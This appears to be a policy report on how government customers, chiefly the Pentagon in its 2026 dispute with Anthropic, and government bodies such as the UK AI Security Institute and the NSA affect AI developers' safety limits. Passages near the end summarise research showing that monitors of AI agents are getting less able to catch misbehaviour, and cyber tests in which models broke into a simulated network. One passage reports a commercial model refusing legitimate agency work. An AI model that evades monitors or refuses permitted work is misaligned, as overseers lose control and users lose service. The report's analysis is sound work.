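A government laboratory that works alongside private ones leaves others able to refuse. A centralised project with a monopoly is more dangerous. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines such a project, aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every kind of mental work. She notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is disputed whether this is feasible.

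The president could then order the location search from people who worked for him, using a model that nobody outside government had. No supplier could decline the work, and no rival would have a model good enough to check the results. Mass surveillance used to require many analysts, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. If a model does their work, far fewer people have to go along with the order.

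But private refusal has rarely stopped governments. Google withdrew from Maven after its employees protested in 2018. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, and another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir took over as the main industry partner. In 2026, OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

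Anthropic's refusal brought publicity, and its dispute with the Pentagon is the main reason the public knows anything about the terms for military AI. Under a state monopoly, the public would lose this source of information unless the monopoly's own staff could speak up safely. Refusal is most effective when only one or two companies can do the job, which is also when a government has the strongest reason to build its own model.

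Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a centralised project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, and longer pauses would need approval from progressively more senior people. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute. Congress would extend whistleblower protection to anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. A special inspector general with technical expertise would audit the project, and a separate team would estimate its risks.

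A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would sit above them. Each major stage of training and internal use would need a supermajority vote of the board. She models it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. Her board could block a stage, while the Safety Board can only make recommendations.

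These are good defences against a dangerous model, but they would do little about the location search. She would confine the board, as far as possible, to technical safety and leave strategic uses to the government. A model could therefore pass every test and then sort citizens' phone records as its operators intended. She calls the concentration of power a serious concern that already exists among the few companies building frontier models, but she puts it outside the scope of her report.

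A board's independence also depends on its members' job security. President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of her models, in June 2025 without giving a reason. A board meant to protect citizens as well as prevent accidents would need members the president couldn't easily remove and some authority over how the government used the AI model.

### Who should set the limits

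Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". He wants several suppliers that all accept any lawful use. That would stop a single company from imposing its views on the Pentagon, and there is a good case for that in a democracy. But it would not help the public learn how officials interpret "lawful".

Toh and Mullins also want less private control, but they would get it by rebuilding the government's own capacity. They argue that decades of outsourcing left a few dominant firms and a military that can't properly oversee what it rents. They would start with the systems for the data that models learn from and turn into intelligence, and would keep buying commercial technology where it makes sense. They accept that this would be inefficient at first and cost more. Their plan would address the problem at Maven, where the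 Pentagon can't freely inspect or alter a system it depends on. It would also cost far less than a public frontier model, but it wouldn't restrain an agency that wanted to misuse a system it owned.

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks both sides of the Anthropic dispute had a point, but that neither should decide. In his view, a company may refuse work it finds objectionable, but a later administration should be able to drop xAI if xAI refused to help with civil-rights enforcement. He wants Congress to specify which AI systems the military can buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public gets to know. His position seems the most convincing one for citizens' data, because a law against searching purchased location data without a warrant would apply equally to a public laboratory, OpenAI and Palantir.

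In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of how they select targets, and would create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The Pentagon has also requested a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would check these systems. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

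A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Because the reports would go to the Pentagon, they would make it a better-informed buyer but would not give citizens more information about its officials.

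## Does a government customer displace a contractor's safety priorities?

A government customer can press against a developer's safety limits, tests and research in at least five ways:

- It can insist on contract terms that override the developer's usage policy.
- It can ask for a custom model that refuses fewer requests.
- It can give the work to a less restrictive supplier, or let the developer know that it might.
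- It can take up the time of researchers who would otherwise study how to keep models under control.
- It can threaten the developer's other business.

The Pentagon did at least four of these to American developers between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Two lawsuits over its treatment of Anthropic, and a third over access to its contracts, have since made much of the record public.

### Anthropic's two limits

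The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025.

By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

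Anthropic had loosened its technical safeguards too. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the two prohibitions in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

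Even Anthropic, which eventually refused the government, had made substantial concessions to it before their 2026 dispute. Many of these were probably sensible, since a ban on hacking that suits the general public makes little sense for a military cyber unit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on surveillance and weapons. He argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. The weapons limit could therefore lapse as models improve, while better models would strengthen his argument about surveillance.

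### The February ultimatum

In a strategy issued on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that wording as covering a model's built-in safeguards as well as its contract terms.

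Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

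Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the changeover. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

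Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military, so Hegseth's words, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic. A developer can survive losing the Pentagon's money but not its supply of chips. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that Hegseth had no legal power over contractors' other business. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower and, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

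Anthropic's lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers, including drug companies and financial firms, had already asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

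Meanwhile, the negotiations continued. On 2 March, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote a memo calling Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### Why one designation fell and the other survived

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and each designation went to a different court.

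| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |
| View of the free-speech claim | The Pentagon punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
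| Position in early December 2026 | Struck down | In force, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that the measures were unlawful retaliation for criticism and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by contractors. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

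The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a recent dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended.

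The district court had considered what appear to be the same events and gave them much less weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

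Neither event is good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, but they are better evidence for the majority's main concern, that a customer can't be sure what a model will refuse. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is a black box, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others in that respect. The two laws' different wording probably helped the Pentagon too, since an American company is easier to describe as "any person" than as "an adversary".

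Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have announced a decision by early December.

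For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't make those contractors cut their other ties with Anthropic. Civilian agencies can't rely on the president's order to ban the company's products. Other developers will have noticed that the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its supply chain for refusing a contract term, without any evidence that the supplier planned to do harm.

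### The case for letting elected governments decide

In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The principle is sound, because voters can remove a president and the legislators who write surveillance law, but not Amodei. If a company's terms forbid something that Congress allows, the company has in effect made public policy.

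Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to their limits, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. If his account is right, a commander might have had to make that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

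Critics of the Pentagon's contracts share some of this unease. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was worrying to have private corporations make decisions in war that are the obligations of states.

Amodei conceded much of this too, saying in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer answers most of the state's case, because a government that can buy elsewhere still decides how its armed forces fight. The argument from democracy justified ending Anthropic's contract, but not frightening the company's other customers or threatening to force it to supply a product it thought unsafe.

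The state's case is much stronger when only one supplier can do the job, because a refusal then works as a veto. The government had an alternative in February, when OpenAI signed an agreement within hours. It came closer to depending on a single supplier in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Officials from several agencies discussed how to use the model's hacking ability, even though the government was still defending its ban in court.

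### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI published its terms the day after the deadline, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The terms barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes automated decisions about people, as in a "social credit" system. The first two limits sound the same as Anthropic's.

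Anthropic wanted outright prohibitions in its contract, whereas OpenAI's agreement allows all lawful purposes and ties its limits to existing rules. For example, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause doesn't restrict this use where no such rule applies. OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but refers to other directives only as "applicable".

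On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance, explicitly including the deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Covering purchased data is a real improvement, because such data is the obvious gap in American surveillance law.

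The amendment also suggests that a government customer doesn't always weaken a developer's limits. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott of ChatGPT had helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash. OpenAI risked losing consumers and staff, who pushed in the opposite direction from the Pentagon. A company whose only customer was the Pentagon would have felt much less of that pressure.

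OpenAI relies more on its cloud-only deployment and filters than on the agreement's wording, and it keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. This is partly right, since a drone with a jammed radio can't reach a data centre. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send instructions to a weapon while the connection lasted, and OpenAI's filters would have to detect and block this.

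OpenAI also claims that other developers removed safeguards for national-security customers and relied on usage policies instead. The California court's account of Claude Gov broadly supports this. Anthropic's terms were stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI has some ability to enforce its terms, if it describes its system accurately.

The Pentagon's choice looks odd because it excluded a supplier that couldn't touch its model after installation, partly for fear of interference, and then signed with OpenAI, which continuously runs and updates its own filters. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon cared most about who has the final say on permitted uses, and OpenAI was willing to accept the government's reading of the law. The Pentagon may also expect to win any later argument over the filters. Altman told his staff he hoped that having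 the best models would make the government keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". No public record shows the filters blocking a military request.

### The request for models that rarely refuse

A government customer might ask a lab for models that rarely refuse requests, rather than argue over its usage policies. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, numbered P00003, that lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver. The agreement defines these as models for national-security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

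OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language. By its account, the document was a Pentagon draft, and the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase doesn't appear in any active contract with the company. The government's lawyer had called the document the signed contract but retracted that statement.

The Intercept had some reason to doubt the denials. It had asked for final documents only, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

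OpenAI's version is still plausible, because the 6 February paper could refer to a later draft with the same number. Even in that version, the Pentagon asked for the phrase. The documents are therefore good evidence that a government customer will ask a developer to weaken a model's refusals, but they provide little evidence that OpenAI agreed.

The request may have a legitimate purpose. Ordinary models refuse many things that a soldier or doctor may properly need, as they did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A careful contract would list the subjects on which the model should be more willing to help and those on which it should still refuse. Neither list appears in the visible text. Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none.

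### What Google and xAI accepted

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI agreed to "all lawful use" before Anthropic's deadline and removed some restrictions in their models. The article relies on unnamed people who knew about the negotiations and doesn't specify which restrictions the companies removed. OpenAI accepted the same clause for GenAI.mil but supplied the public version of ChatGPT, with its normal refusals.

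| Developer | "All lawful uses" | Published limits on military use | Safeguards in the Pentagon's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Refused | Two outright prohibitions | Training, plus monitoring that can't intervene |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Three, mostly tied to existing rules | Filters that OpenAI says it runs in the cloud |
| Google | Accepted | None known for this work | Fewer than in its ordinary model |
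| xAI | Accepted | None known for this work | Fewer than in its ordinary model |

Competition seems to have mattered. Albergotti reports that some OpenAI employees favoured the GenAI.mil deal because they didn't want to give xAI's Grok an advantage. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and they were a real alternative, so Anthropic lost the contract by refusing but did little to restrain the Pentagon.

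Developers may also relax their rules before any negotiation starts. OpenAI's terms explicitly banned military use until 2024. In 2025 Google reversed its ban on AI for surveillance and for technologies meant mainly to injure people. Both companies signed their first $200 million agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. It is hard to tell whether they changed their rules to win such work or because they had changed their minds about it. A study that looked only for pressure during contract talks would miss these changes.

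The requirement could also spread to civilian government. In early 2026 the General Services Administration drafted a clause that would require AI systems to be available for "any lawful" government use and prohibit them from refusing a task because of the developer's own discretionary policies. This goes further than a promise not to sue over misuse, because it governs how the model behaves. A developer might have to train a separate government version or stop selling to civilian agencies. The agency doesn't appear to have adopted the clause by December 2026.

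### Could Anthropic afford to refuse?

Cynics could say that Anthropic kept its principles because doing so cost it little money. Its Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, or 0.15% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

But that comparison uses the wrong date. When Amodei refused in February, revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, according to Particle News, so the agreement was worth up to 0.7% of that. He also had to consider the wider threats. Anthropic put its potential loss at "multiple billions of dollars", or at least $2 billion. The company made that estimate for a lawsuit and had a strong incentive to make it large, but carrying out the Nvidia threat alone could have done far more damage.

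| Firm | Yearly revenue | Yearly revenue at risk | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, agreement only | $68 billion | Up to $100 million | 0.15% |
| Anthropic in February, agreement only | $14 billion | Up to $100 million | 0.7% |
| Anthropic in February, all threats carried out | $14 billion | At least $2 billion | At least 14% |
| Hypothetical firm living on defence contracts | $500 million | $300 million | 60% |

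The agreement was easy to give up, but the refusal as a whole carried a serious risk. The refusal also brought Anthropic benefits, including new users and the goodwill of researchers whom every developer wants to hire. Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled by the time it filed its first papers for a share sale a few months later, though Amodei could not have counted on that in February.

The hypothetical firm would find it much harder to refuse. Suppose it makes a profit of $50 million and spends $270 million on the government work. If it lost the contract and could cut only half of those costs within a year, it would make a loss of $115 million that year. Its directors would probably sign the clause. More likely still, they would never have written a usage policy that could annoy their main customer, and outsiders would see no dispute. A government that wants a supplier to keep its own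 safety limits therefore has a reason to prefer one with plenty of other customers.

A company that depends little on government contracts can refuse the government's terms, but it may still accept them. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms even though its parent company has revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which made the same agreement even less important to its finances than to Anthropic's. There are only four developers to compare, but the views of their leaders and staff seem to explain their decisions better than their finances do.

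Governance may help preserve a contractor's safety priorities. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it has a legal duty to balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. Shareholders who regret losing Pentagon business would therefore struggle to force a policy change, though the directors it elects could still decide that working with the military was the responsible course.

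### Limits on use and research on control

The Anthropic dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, whereas research on keeping models under control aims to make sure that a model does what its operators intend and doesn't deceive them or resist correction. A developer could do excellent research of this kind while accepting every lawful use, and refusing all military work wouldn't guarantee that it did.

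There is little sign so far that government contracts have changed control research. The money amounts to at most about 0.4% of what a leading developer spends on research compute, which is too little to redirect a whole laboratory.

Staff time is a more likely problem. According to The Intercept, the 2025 agreements called for all four companies to send engineers and policy experts to join the Pentagon in simulated crises, give briefings, and refine models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI has also promised to involve cleared safety and alignment researchers in its classified work. If a developer had 100 people studying control and sent ten of them to help a customer, it would lose a tenth of that research, even if the contract was worth little.

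Those ten people might learn something useful, because they would see how models fail in real operations, which few researchers can do. The customer would benefit from more reliable models, and unreliability was Amodei's stated reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But much of what the ten people learned would be secret, so colleagues without clearance couldn't use it.

Requests for custom models could affect control research more than the contracts' size suggests. Developers train models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and they use similar training to make them honest and willing to accept correction. Removing some refusals can unintentionally change other behaviour, so each custom version needs its own tests. The D.C. Circuit also counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the evidence of a security risk. A developer that wants Pentagon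 work now has a reason to train fewer restrictions into the models it offers.

To tell whether government contracts have displaced safety work, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing power each developer gave to control research before and after it signed a contract. The companies don't publish these figures regularly. Anthropic's 6% estimate dates from more than four months after the Pentagon dropped the company, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

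## Does a body inside government keep its own safety priorities?

A minister can press a public institute much as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, and the institute has fewer ways to resist because it has no other customers and can't sue over a change in its instructions. Two institutes changed their names under such pressure in 2025: Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

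### What changed besides the names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government promised that AISI's work wouldn't change, and the work did change little.

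Bias was only ever a small part of that work. An early progress report warned about racially biased pictures from image generators, but bias is not among the research areas that the AI Security Institute listed in 2026. The list still includes alignment (whether models reliably behave as intended), control, and "human influence", which covers how AI systems could sway people's views. Human influence is close to the free-speech disputes Kyle wanted to avoid, yet the institute published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* after the renaming. In June 2026 it followed this with a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

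The American change was more substantial. In March 2025 NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement that, according to Wired, dropped all mention of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the institute's new name, CAISI, and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its testing work and took on assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Opposing foreign regulation is normally a trade ministry's job, and it fits badly with testing the products of the companies being regulated.

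| | AISI | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | Bias | Fairness and "responsible AI" |
| Kept | Weapons, cyber, safeguards, alignment, control, persuasion | Cyber, biological and chemical tests; voluntary agreements |
| Added | Criminal misuse | Foreign models; opposing foreign regulation |
| Budget | £100 million to start the taskforce in 2023; £66 million a year by 2026 | $10 million in 2024; about $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan |
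| Leaders | Chair and chief scientist stayed through the renaming | Director left four months before it |
| Published work | Continued, and now names the models | Joint tests of American models before; mostly Chinese models after; nothing new by November 2026 |

The two institutes had jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. CAISI's best-known publication under its new name was a September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's narratives. Those findings are useful, and CAISI went on testing American models in private. But the public learned less about the American companies that the administration wanted to help than about their Chinese competitors.

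The British institute's name changed more than its work. The US institute's work changed too, but its turn towards national security began before it was renamed. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up a testing taskforce with the Pentagon and other security agencies.

### How a government presses its own institute

AISI is a directorate of the science department, so no law protects its budget, remit or director. A minister can therefore remove a subject from its work just by giving a speech, as Kyle did with bias. Kyle said in November 2024 that he planned to make AISI an arm's-length body, but two years later it was still a directorate.

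Budget cuts can weaken safety work even when they don't target it. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American power companies and hospitals defend themselves. The agency lost about 1,000 people, a third of its staff, and then had to furlough many of the rest during a 75-day shutdown of its parent department. By May 2026 it was trying to hire more than 300 people, just as AI models were becoming much better at hacking.

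Appointments are a gentler form of influence. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while she was AISI's chief technology officer. As vice-chair, she is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office. Links like these get a worrying test result to the prime minister quickly. They may also make it awkward for AISI to publish something that embarrasses him.

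AISI relies on the security agencies for knowledge that few civilians have. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. These partners can improve a test, but they also have good reasons to keep some results secret.

Diplomacy may have affected the name. On 11 February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Kyle announced the new name three days later. The timing suggests that he wanted to please Washington, but his government also had its own reasons to sound keener on economic growth, and there is no proof either way.

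AISI has since become useful to British foreign policy. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. This role gives it some reason not to offend the governments and companies that talk to it.

### The NSA as tester and user

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic-spying agency. The NSA's director helps set a classified standard for how capable a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", and then decides which models meet it. The government asks developers for access to covered models for up to 30 days before they release the models to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical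 infrastructure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict outside work. But the centres it names work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the government as a customer than of the developers.

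The White House finished the detailed testing framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified. The White House also refused to release the framework itself, which isn't classified and which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed in draft. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

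By then a coalition from the left and the right was demanding publication. Stan notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy, Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

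Some of the secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and a list of dangerous hacking tasks could help criminals. Neither reason explains why the public can't know what happens to a model that fails, or whether its developer can appeal.

It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. Hess (2026) raised the question in July in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. In December, VandeHei (2026) described the arrangement in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* as something like "a secret regulatory regime". He reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause mathematical research that could help break encryption. It is unclear whether all three did so.

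Refusing such a request is harder for a company that also sells to the government. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August, while lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", companies were suggesting ideas that would let them keep getting federal contracts.

The NSA is a customer too. Its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Two weeks later, its cybersecurity chief looked forward to AI doing "much faster" the work that now takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

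Suppose the NSA's testers discover that an unreleased model can find serious flaws in a popular phone. The agency would protect Americans by telling the manufacturer and asking the model's developer for stronger safeguards, but it would be better able to spy on foreign targets if it left the flaws unreported and used the model to find more.

NIST has faced a similar conflict before. In 2006 it approved an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built in a weakness that let it read other people's messages, and NIST withdrew the method the next year.

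The evidence from December 2026 is more favourable to the NSA. After the companies reported their progress on encryption, the agency publicly warned organisations to upgrade and published specific guidance, sooner than the companies had expected. An agency that cared only about breaking codes would have kept quiet. VandeHei also argues that no other federal agency has the technical staff to attack the top models and handle an encryption crisis. This is probably right, but one reason is that Congress has given CAISI so little money.

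### What AISI has published

AISI is the best evidence that a public body can keep its safety priorities. It continued to fund alignment research after ministers took "safety" out of its name. In the first two days of December 2026, it published two sets of results that a company might have preferred to keep private.

The first came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took AISI five months to build. AISI had planted a weakness for models to find in each of its earlier networks, but it planted none in this one. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

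| OpenAI model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attack took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had expected the network to last much longer. It acknowledged that the test was limited because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

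These results were easier for OpenAI to accept than they might seem, because OpenAI had already put GPT-6.2 Astra in its own "Critical" category for hacking ability, and AISI said its results supported that rating.

The second report is a better sign of independence, because it casts doubt on a method that several developers rely on. AI agents increasingly work for long periods without supervision, so developers often use another model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let such a monitor catch bad behaviour and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

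The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, so they need a way to catch a misbehaving agent before it causes harm.

AISI could publish both reports because it has no product to sell and loses nothing when a model does badly. A developer that announced its monitoring was getting weaker might lose customers or give a regulator a reason to delay its next model.

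AISI may even gain from alarming findings, since they help to justify its testing budget. In July it warned that lower-budget tests can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning is plausible, because an AI agent with more computing power can try more attacks, but it also suits an institute that wants more computing power. AISI lists the flaws in its own tests, which is some protection against exaggeration. It also reports good news. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that every system it tested was still vulnerable, but that AISI's experts now needed several hours, rather than minutes as before, to find a general way past a model's safeguards.

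As far as the public can tell, AISI hasn't yet had to defend an unwelcome finding against ministers. Its December reports supported what the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was already arguing. On 30 November he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

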